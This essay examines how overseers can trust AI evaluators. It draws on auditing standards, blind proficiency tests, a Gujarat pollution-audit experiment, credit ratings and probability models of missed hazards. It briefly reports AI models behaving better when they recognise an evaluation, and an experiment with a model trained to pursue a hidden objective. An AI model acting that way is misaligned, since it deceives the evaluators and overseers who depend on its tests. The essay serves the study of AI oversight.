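Evidence about an expert's interests is often the easiest for a novice to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is large enough that a reader should want to know who paid for a study, but it doesn't prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, since companies may have chosen to study their more promising drugs. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, which are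 harder for an outsider to see. A research community might, for instance, overstate its results to attract funding. In AI evaluation, a shared bias could lead evaluators to understate risks if they need developers' cooperation, or to overstate them if their donors fear a catastrophe.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He points out that novices can check some of them without being experts, because a question only experts can answer today may later become one that anyone can answer. Few people can predict the date of an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone watching on the day can see whether it happens. A novice who has seen someone get many such answers right can infer that the person is an expert. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can also vouch for others.

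This works for some of what AI evaluators report. An evaluator who claims to have broken a model's safeguards can demonstrate this to a layperson, but one who found no danger has no similar demonstration to give. If specialists find that a model gives no serious help with a pathogen and no attack follows, they may have been right, or nobody may have tried to use the model for one. By the time anyone learns whether they were right, the developer may have replaced the model several times. Overseers therefore have the least evidence of evaluators' skill for reports that find no danger, which are the reports they most need to rely on.

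### What auditors do about specialists

Financial auditors have faced a version of this problem for decades. A company's accounts may depend on the size of an oil field or the cost of future pensions, which an accountant can't estimate, so the auditor brings in an engineer or an actuary.

The main international standard is ISA 620, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, or IAASB (2026), amended in January. The auditor must evaluate the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. "Capabilities" means whether the expert can use that competence on the job in question, given the time and resources available. If the competence or capabilities are inadequate, or the auditor cannot reduce a threat to the expert's objectivity to an acceptable level, the auditor may not use the work. The auditor must also evaluate the work itself, asking whether:

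- the findings are reasonable and consistent with other evidence;
- the significant assumptions and methods are reasonable;
- the important source data are relevant, complete and accurate.

The ban applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026) explains that the older text only implied the ban. An international forum of audit regulators was among those who wanted it stated explicitly. Other respondents, noting that experts are scarce in some countries, asked the board to confirm that safeguards could address a conflict of interest. The board kept that option for problems with an expert's objectivity, but safeguards cannot make up for a lack of competence.

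The board also added the ban to ISAE 3000, its standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial information. An accounting firm that signs an opinion on an AI system under ISAE 3000 will have to refuse the work of an evaluator it finds incompetent. IAASB notes that ethical rules may also prohibit using an expert whose competence the firm cannot determine. Applied strictly, such a rule could exclude many AI evaluators, including competent ones with no recognised way to prove their competence.

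The American equivalent is *AS 1210*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. It requires the auditor to consider a specialist's licence or certification, experience with the type of work, and reputation in the field. The less objective the specialist, the more the auditor must do to evaluate the data, assumptions and methods. If objectivity is low, the auditor must treat the work like that of the company's own specialist. An auditor who hires an expert still has "sole responsibility" for the opinion under the Hong Kong version of ISA 620, from HKICPA, the city's accounting institute.

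These standards use several of Goldman's criteria and add a check on the source data, which a non-expert can partly do. The consulting firm in the example could not grade a virology transcript, but it could ask how many test runs the developer's software recorded, how many of them reached the specialists, and who chose them.

Auditors do not always make such checks. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025) acknowledges that a specialist's work is often not fully transparent to the auditor, and describes faults that the board's inspectors have found. Some auditors put the report of a company's specialist in the file and did nothing else with it. Others tested the financial data behind an estimate but not the geological or employee data that the company had supplied. The PCAOB does not give counts, so these examples do not show how common the faults are.

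Auditors can also interfere too much. In a 2020 study, the accounting researcher Emily Griffith interviewed auditors and valuation specialists about fair values, which are estimates of what an asset would sell for. She found that auditors sometimes made the specialists' work conform to the auditors' view. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but auditors have an obvious motive, because they have to sign the opinion and an awkward finding makes that harder. An AI assurer that hires an evaluation organisation will face the same temptation.

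### The regress of mistrust

An overseer who doubts an auditor can have the auditor checked, but whoever does the checking will need checking too. Michael Power calls this the "regress of mistrust". Lam and colleagues connect it to secrecy. Many AI auditors publish neither their procedures nor their results, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, so nobody can measure how well their audits work. An overseer with doubts can then do little except add another layer of checking.

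Financial auditing has added several layers of oversight. Auditors check the specialists, the PCAOB inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the PCAOB. A separate oversight board also issued a certificate confirming that the IAASB followed due process in writing the new text of ISA 620. AI assurance may add similar layers. In fathomai's article, Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues that because clients pay their auditors, accreditors must oversee the audit firms to make sure that everyone follows the rules.

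Accreditors can catch frauds and sloppy firms. But if each layer examines only the paperwork of the layer below, nobody has looked at the evidence and Hardwig's condition remains unmet. Legal liability gives evaluators a reason to be careful, but incompetent ones would still lack the skill to find faults. Who would be liable for a failed AI evaluation is also still almost entirely unresolved, fathomai reports. The regress stops only where someone can compare an expert's answer with the truth without trusting another expert.

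### Tests with known answers

Goldman mentions a simple way to judge an expert, which is to look at how the expert did on a test. A juror who did not see a crime cannot check what an eyewitness saw, but can learn how the witness did on an eye test. Laboratory proficiency testing uses the same idea. Someone prepares a sample with known contents, the laboratory analyses it, and an inspector who may know no chemistry compares the result with the known contents.

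US federal rules known as CLIA require medical laboratories to take such tests. An approved outside programme sends each laboratory samples for most of the common tests it performs, typically five at a time, three times a year. Staff must treat them like patients' samples and may not send them to another laboratory or compare answers with one. The pass mark is usually 80%, but 100% for blood typing. A laboratory that keeps failing can lose the right to perform the test.

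The weakness of this arrangement is that staff know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them, much as an AI model may behave better when it recognises an evaluation. The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence for criminal cases, therefore began mixing invented cases into its ordinary work in 2015. By the end of 2018, its quality staff had submitted 973 of these blind samples. Analysts had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

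AI evaluators could take tests of this kind. In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment that came close to such a test. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it. Four teams are too few to rank evaluators, but a lawyer can understand the result. The experiment also suggests that an evaluator's score depends on its access as well as its skill.

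A regulator could test an evaluator by hiding doctored transcripts among real ones or by commissioning models with planted faults. It would also need to include clean material, since otherwise an evaluator that flagged everything would get a perfect score. The test would not need to be large. An evaluator that misses three faults in ten would find all the faults in a test with ten planted only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰), assuming its chances of finding each fault are independent.

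A test with planted faults stops the regress because the person who set it knows the answer. The overseer must still trust that person to keep the answer key secret and choose realistic faults. This takes less trust than accepting a verdict on an unfamiliar model, and others can examine the key afterwards. A good score is still limited evidence, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of, and the ones that worry overseers most may be ones nobody has imagined. A skilled evaluator may also do careless work on a real job or receive incomplete records. Random re-inspection of real work, which researchers tried with pollution audits in Gujarat, is a better check on carelessness.

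### When checking the process replaces checking the truth

Checking experts carries a risk that Power has warned about since the 1990s. Organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and auditors come to examine systems and documents instead of what they are supposed to assess. An auditor who files a specialist's report on an oil field without examining it completes the file but learns nothing about the field. An AI evaluator could likewise hold a certificate, declare its interests, follow an approved method and still miss a dangerous capability. The overseer would then feel safer than before because everyone in the chain had followed the rules.

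The objection is a good one, but the official cannot examine the model directly and so can only choose between better and worse indirect evidence. Power's later work is also less gloomy than his phrase suggests. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) models how auditing keeps expanding, and concludes that auditing is not inherently "value-subverting" and may even add value.

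Indirect evidence of an evaluator's skill is much more useful if someone regularly compares it with the truth. A certificate from a body that publishes how often its holders find planted faults is much stronger evidence than a certificate for attending a course, because a bad evaluator could fail to earn it. But evaluators could practise on familiar faults and become good at finding nothing else, so test setters would have to keep changing the faults, and they could draw on real ones. Whenever a serious fault comes to light in a released model, a regulator could also look up which evaluators had examined that version without reporting it, and keep a count for each evaluator.

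## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

An evaluator able to find a fault may still have reasons not to report it. If the company being evaluated chose the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again, the evaluator may lose future work if its report is harsh. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

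Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to commission a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. To keep audits honest, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years running. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards did not work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not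 taken.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and slightly more than half of them carried on as before. For the others, chosen at random, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
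- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the re-measurements. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end, the same colleges re-measured pollution at a sample of the plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. Of these auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed compliance. The pattern was especially clear for soot and dust, where auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit and the re-measurements put 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. A reading just under the limit keeps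 the plant out of trouble and looks more believable than a very low one.

Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. They still made some false reports, since 39% of their soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the re-measurements.

The plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their emissions averaged 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants'. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, against a legal limit of 30. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters,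 and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for the worst offenders, so they had the most to lose from an honest report.

The new system might have looked better simply because more honest firms volunteered for it. To rule this out, the researchers compared each audit firm with itself, since nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new rules than at a plant under the old ones. A firm's honesty therefore depended on the rules it worked under, and a regulator could not have solved the problem just by finding better firms. A stricter comparison, which measures each report against the colleges' readings, finds an effect in the same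 direction but is too imprecise to rule out chance.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the effects, because the researchers introduced them together. With 473 plants, a separate group for each change would have been too small to give a clear answer. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay. This hints that paying for accuracy mattered, but something else may have changed at the same time.

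The researchers also expected the four parts to depend on each other. Auditors could take a higher fee and carry on as before if no one re-checked their work, and they would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. A government that copied only the central pool therefore could not count on the same result. The package cost roughly $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have colluded with the auditors over a longer period.

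### Evidence from credit ratings

Credit rating is closer to frontier AI evaluation in one respect, because a few well-known firms do most of the work. The borrower usually pays for the rating. According to InvestmentNews' *Credit raters favor companies that pay them the most*, Jess Cornaggia and co-authors studied Moody's ratings and found that they were most inflated for the types of debt that earned the agencies the most revenue. They measured accuracy with a ratio that is higher when low ratings more reliably go with defaults. Treasury & Risk's *Big spenders rank higher* (2011) reports ratios of 0.44 for city and state bonds, whose issuers typically pay least, 0.40 for company bonds, 0.30 for banks and financial firms, and 0.16 for asset-backed securities. Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011) adds that Moody's had downgraded 6% of A-rated municipal bonds after five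 years, compared with 27% of A-rated corporate bonds and 53% of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold as securities.

These kinds of debt differ in more than their fees. A city can raise taxes to pay its creditors, and the housing crash hit bundles of mortgages especially hard. Moody's objected that the study relied too heavily on rating changes from the financial crisis. Comparing different agencies' ratings of the same borrower is fairer. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that did this with one agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider where the borrower-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

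Changing who pays does not guarantee better ratings. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies paid by borrowers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and at best equally accurate. Investors who already own a bond also gain from a high rating. Large fees seem to put pressure on ratings, but agencies paid in the same way can still differ greatly in quality.

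### Five kinds of independence

An AI evaluator can depend on the auditee for its appointment, pay, access, methods and freedom to publish. Most current rules address pay much more than the other four.

The New York City and Illinois laws bar auditors from having financial interests in the companies they audit, and Illinois also bans fees that depend on the result of the audit. Brundage and colleagues support such a ban but consider it insufficient, because an auditor may still think that future work depends on a favourable report. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly keep every client below that level.

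The auditee chooses the auditor under almost all of these laws. Langenbucher (2026) notes in *AI Gatekeepers* that New York City does not even require the auditor to hold a licence or other credential. The EU's AI Act is much stricter. Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and may not do consultancy work that could compromise their judgement. A provider can still generally choose its notified body, except for some biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities put into service. For those systems, the public authority that supervises the market must act as the notified body.

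An evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on the developer for access. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, which may put implicit pressure on them to avoid damaging findings. METR refuses company money, which removes one source of pressure but not this one. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires platforms to give auditors access, so a platform cannot lawfully shut out an auditor for being critical.

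A company can influence the methods used to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit of the hiring-software company Pymetrics in which the company helped to frame the questions. The auditors called this a "cooperative audit". OpenAI's practice of giving evaluators a list of claims to test raises a similar concern. A law can reduce this influence by fixing the method, as New York City's does for the main calculation, but the auditor may then have little reason to look for anything else.

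The embedding contracts and the Illinois law leave the company some control over what outsiders can read. An otherwise independent evaluator could therefore be unable to tell the public what it found.

### Better access or capture?

Embedding evaluators in a company gives them better access but also brings them closer to the people whose work they judge. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. But he also warns that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the staff drinks on Friday night, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University,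 calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Research in other industries supports the worry. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, which found that auditors were more lenient towards companies they had inspected before. The evidence for replacing auditors regularly is mixed, partly because auditors need time to understand a complicated organisation. Gujarat's three-year limit did not keep its auditors honest.

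Evaluators still have reason to work inside the company, because even a perfectly impartial outsider cannot report on logs and conversations that the company does not share. As a compromise, some of an evaluator's staff could gather evidence inside the company while colleagues who have never worked there write the conclusions. A 2011 study of credit rating by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite, offers a little support for this. It found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations more accurately than its more business-oriented ratings team.

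Anthropic's right to redact is also disputed. Amodei has said it would not cover a finding that was merely unfavourable, but Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects political and commercial considerations to decide what the company removes. Chiodo goes too far, because some findings, such as details of how a model helped with a pathogen, would be dangerous to publish. Edwards's concern is harder to answer while the company decides what counts as sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending such disagreements to arbitration.

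More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, tried to set basic terms in an open letter of 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least the following:

- Evaluators should control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
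- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them share where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction should follow a time-limited process and protect only critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
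- Companies should not retaliate, for example by suing, when evaluators choose reasonable methods or reach unflattering conclusions. Evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conflict.
- Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable work, and should include private conversations with staff.

The signatories describe embedding as a complement to other oversight, such as wider access for independent researchers. Their conditions cover access, methods and publication well, and partly cover pay. But the company still chooses its evaluators, and nobody re-checks a sample of their work, so two central parts of the Gujarat package are missing.

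Even these conditions have proved hard to obtain, and evaluators who depend on an invitation are in a weak position to insist on better terms. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot with Transluce that falls short of the letter's conditions on access and publication.

### Ties between evaluators and laboratories

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the evaluators were too close to the companies even before they had desks there. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Critics also point to links with effective altruism, a movement whose donors have supported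 much of the research on AI safety.

METR replied that it takes no money from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a laboratory are well suited to judge its models.

The reply about timing reasonably defends that investigation, but it does not cover METR's current work inside OpenAI. METR could deal with the conflict fairly easily by disclosing it and keeping the person concerned off OpenAI projects. The broader complaint combines the suspicion that friends and former colleagues at a laboratory might make an evaluator too lenient with the suspicion that donors who fear a catastrophe might make it too alarmist. These biases are unlikely to offset each other exactly, and an overseer can learn more by asking which of them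 could have affected a particular finding.

Elon Musk has suggested avoiding the problem by having American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. A rival would have the expertise and no reason to be lenient, but it would gain from a damaging report. It also could not qualify as a notified body under the AI Act, which requires these bodies to be independent of the provider's competitors.

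### Comparing the remedies

**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between a company and its auditor. They reduce the temptation to please a future employer or protect former colleagues, but they don't change who chooses or pays the auditor. In a field with so few specialists, a long wait could also exclude many of the best-qualified people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could instead do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who has no such ties. Similarly, they say the lead auditor should not directly hold shares in the company, while other team members should disclose theirs.

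Under **pooled funding**, the company being audited does not pay its auditor directly. The money could come from a levy on developers, a regulator-run fund, or businesses that use the models in high-stakes work. The cost looks manageable. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months with substantial access to non-public information might cost $1 million or more, so auditing ten developers once a year could cost somewhat over $10 million annually.

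Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer mainly cares about losses that its policies cover, and a catastrophe could cause far greater losses. They do not recommend any one model, since there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

If a regulator assigns auditors, companies can't shop for a lenient one. Raji and colleagues favour either letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor or paying auditors from a central fund, but a central fund would not prevent shopping if the company still chose who received the money. Assignment requires a reasonable number of competent firms. Gujarat had 42 in the first year of the experiment, whereas frontier AI has a handful of specialist organisations, several of which already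 work for the same companies. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it does with an AI developer.

Random re-checks give an auditor a reason to be accurate whoever pays. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body for auditors could have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for wastewater. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model and its records, and let in a second team, which few companies would do without a legal duty. The two teams might also disagree in good faith, because methods for measuring how much a model helps with a pathogen are less settled than methods for testing a water sample. Re-checks would therefore work best at first on narrow questions, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described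 and reported all the results.

**Liability** makes the auditor pay for some of the harm when it wrongly gives a good report. Under strict liability, the auditor must pay even if it was careful. Supporters of strict liability for financial auditors and rating agencies argue that injured outsiders are more willing to sue than the auditor's own client, and that courts would not have to determine what a careful auditor would have done.

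Langenbucher argues against strict liability for AI auditors. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled meaning, so the outcomes of lawsuits would be hard to predict and insurance would be expensive. Auditors might respond by demanding precautions that do little good. An auditor also usually gets only the data and model access it needs for a specific question, so another party is often better placed to prevent harm. And the public tends to read a certificate as approval of the whole product, even though the auditor may have checked only one aspect of it.

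The PIP breast implant scandal shows how unpredictable even ordinary liability can be. PIP, a French manufacturer, had filled its implants with industrial silicone, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had assessed the company without discovering this. The EU's highest court held that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, and left damages to national law. German courts then cleared TÜV, while French courts found it negligent for the same conduct. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

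Langenbucher would rely instead on accreditation, independence rules and public disclosure of testing methods. Her point about access is convincing as long as the developer controls what the auditor sees. Her point about unsettled standards is weaker as an argument against strict liability in particular, because a court deciding whether an auditor was negligent also needs a standard for what a careful AI auditor does. A narrower rule could avoid much of this difficulty by making auditors liable for describing tests they did not run or leaving out results they had. It would also give an auditor a good reason to refuse to sign when a developer withholds records.

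## How do errors combine along a chain?

Better incentives would make auditors more careful, but every link in a chain still fails sometimes. How much an overseer should rely on a report depends on how those failures combine, which we can estimate roughly with simple probability. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Links in series

Suppose the model in the health official's case really could give serious help with a dangerous pathogen. The official learns of this only if four steps succeed. The hazard has to show up in the transcripts (say, with probability 0.8), the specialists have to notice it (0.8), the firm has to put it in the signed report (0.9), and the official has to understand it (0.9). Each figure is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier ones did, so they multiply:

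0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

No single step looks bad, yet the official misses the hazard almost half the time.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are hazardous and the chain never raises a false alarm. The official learns of 104 hazardous models and gets clean reports on the other 96, as well as on the 800 safe models. So 96 of the 896 clean reports are wrong, and a clean report lowers the chance of a hazard from 20% to about 11%. If the probability of reporting falls from 0.9 to 0.5, perhaps because the firm hopes the developer will hire it again, the official learns of only 29% of the hazardous models, and a clean report lowers the chance only to about 15%.

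In that second chain, reporting is the weakest link, and improving it helps the most. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the overall figure from 0.29 to 0.35, while adding 0.1 to any other link lifts it to only 0.32. This is because an improvement to one link is multiplied by the product of the others, which is largest for the weakest link. Even if the other three links were perfect, the total would be only 0.5. These figures compare equal improvements, so a stronger link may still be the better one to work on if it is easier to improve.

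A chain can also report hazards that do not exist. The table uses the first chain, which finds 52% of real hazards, and varies only how often it raises an alarm about a safe model.

| False alarms on safe models | Chance of a hazard after a clean report | Chance of a hazard after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 56% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% |
| 52% | 20% | 20% |

False alarms make a chain's alarms much less reliable, but have less effect on the reliability of its clean reports. In the last row, the chain raises alarms equally often about safe and hazardous models, so its reports don't help tell them apart. A detection rate therefore means little on its own, and Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors whose performance has been measured to publish their false alarm rate beside it. An official who has chased several false alarms may also take the next alarm less seriously, which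 weakens the last link in the chain.

An average of 52% can also hide a lot of variation. Suppose half of all hazards are blatant and pass every link, while the subtle half pass the four links with probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The average at each link is unchanged. The chain looks better because it finds 62% of hazards overall, but it finds only 23% of the subtle ones.

### Checkers in parallel

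A natural remedy is to have a second team look at the same evidence and to act if either team finds something. If the teams miss a hazard with probabilities a and b, and their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability ab. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1−a)b(1−b))

Here r is the correlation between the two teams' misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when two equally good teams always miss the same things. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, which is the covariance of the two misses divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is P(both miss) − ab, the extra chance of missing together, and the standard deviations are √(a(1−a)) and √(b(1−b)).

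If two teams each miss 30% of hazards, both miss the same 9% of hazards when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) and the same 19.5% when r = 0.5. The second team therefore catches 70% of what the first missed when r = 0, but only 35% when r = 0.5.

In the official's chain, adding a second team of specialists with the same 20% miss rate would raise the overall figure from 0.52 to 0.62 if its misses were unrelated to the first team's, and to 0.57 if r were 0.5. A clean report would then leave the chance of a hazard at about 9% or 10% instead of 11%, a small improvement for a second investigation. More teams reading the same transcripts could not raise the figure above 0.65, because the other three links would stay the same. Each team may also add false alarms. If two teams each raise false alarms on 10% of safe models, independently of each other, 19% of safe models will get at least one.

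For larger panels, statisticians use an effective number of independent checkers. Suppose n checkers have the same miss rate, and every pair has the same correlation r. Write v for the variance of one checker's misses. The variance of the panel's average is then

v × (1 + (n−1)r) / n

For independent checkers it would be v divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

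With r at 0.5, two checkers are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67 and ten are worth 1.82. As n grows, the figure approaches 1/r from below, so in this case no panel is worth more than two independent checkers.

The effective number describes how much the panel's average verdict varies, but not how likely the whole panel is to miss the same fault, which may matter more to an overseer. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an example with a 10% miss rate and a correlation of about 0.44, which they inferred from a panel of AI judges. If the correlation comes from a fixed set of faults that nobody on the panel can see, nine checkers all miss a fault 4.6% of the time, and adding more hardly helps. If it comes from faults that vary smoothly in difficulty, all nine miss a fault only 0.9% of the time, and the rate keeps falling as checkers are added. Pairs of checkers behave identically in both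 cases, so telling the cases apart requires comparing at least three checkers at a time.

### Why separate teams miss the same things

The classic evidence on how errors combine comes from software. Engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by a vote among the versions. This depended on the teams making different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

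The researchers gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss it with each other. Each of the 27 resulting programs had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

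Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight programs failed.

Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. For instance, a program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. Having the same teachers did not explain the common faults, because those found in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame either. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with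 others.

The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. The experiment also did not show that redundancy is useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that groups of three programs voting by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs. An overseer would probably benefit from a second opinion, but could not calculate its value by multiplying two miss rates. According to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun to experiment with many versions of a program again because language models have made them easy to write, so the idea may get more testing soon.

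Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how teams can fail together without any contact. Applied to auditing, it gives each hazard a difficulty, which is the share of all the checkers one might have hired who would miss it. Two separately hired checkers miss any particular hazard independently, so both miss it with a probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all hazards, this comes to

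P(both miss) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to find. Otherwise, the checkers miss the same hazards more often than independence predicts. Suppose half of all hazards are easy and half are hard, and each checker misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each checker still misses 30% overall, but both miss 1% of the easy hazards and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall instead of 9%. A hazard that one checker missed is more likely to be a hard one, so the other checker is more likely to miss it too.

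The overseer can reduce this problem by choosing a second checker who finds different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams write by different methods. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. If the second checker in the example misses 50% of the hazards that are easy for the first and 10% of the hard ones, both miss only 5% of all hazards, which is less than if they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system, but they still expect some benefit from using different methods, provided that the methods are about equally good. If the second checker is much worse than the first, the overseer may be worse off than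 with a second copy of the first, even if the two checkers are very different.

This suggests that an AI audit should pay for a different kind of evidence before paying for another reading of the same transcripts. A team that interviews the developer's staff, or runs its own tests on the model, will struggle with different hazards from a team that reads what the developer sent. To get the full benefit, the overseer also has to act when any one team raises an alarm. Littlewood and colleagues show that when two out of three must agree, using diverse methods can make a system less reliable. An evaluator with an unusual method adds little if two conventional evaluators can outvote it.

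### What multiplication leaves out

The first link in the official's chain was a 0.8 chance that the hazard shows up in the transcripts. That figure assumes that chance decides which transcripts the specialists read. Suppose the developer has 20 transcripts, each with a 0.2 probability of showing the hazard, and the specialists receive five. If someone draws the five at random, the hazard appears in at least one of them 67% of the time. If the developer picks the five most reassuring, it almost never appears, because at least 16 of the 20 would have to show it. Other teams given the same five would almost always miss the hazard too, whatever their methods.

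As a partial answer, Ghanem and Al-Bander propose attaching a statement of scope to every record that matters. The statement identifies the set of records from which this record came, whether the observation ran to the end, and what anyone left out and why. Without it, a record can support conclusions only about the part that someone observed. A developer could still lie in the statement, but a regulator could more easily punish a false statement than an omission that nobody had asked about.

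The formulas cover only misses and false alarms, so they leave out dropped qualifications. Suppose a report contains four qualifications, such as "in English only", and passes through three summaries in turn. If each summary independently keeps each qualification with probability 0.8, any given qualification reaches the overseer about half the time, and all four reach the overseer about 7% of the time.

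Wording that is passed on unchanged can also mislead. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, warn that "uplift", the usual term for the help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning in a high-level claim than in the claims beneath it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people understood the assessment "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure.

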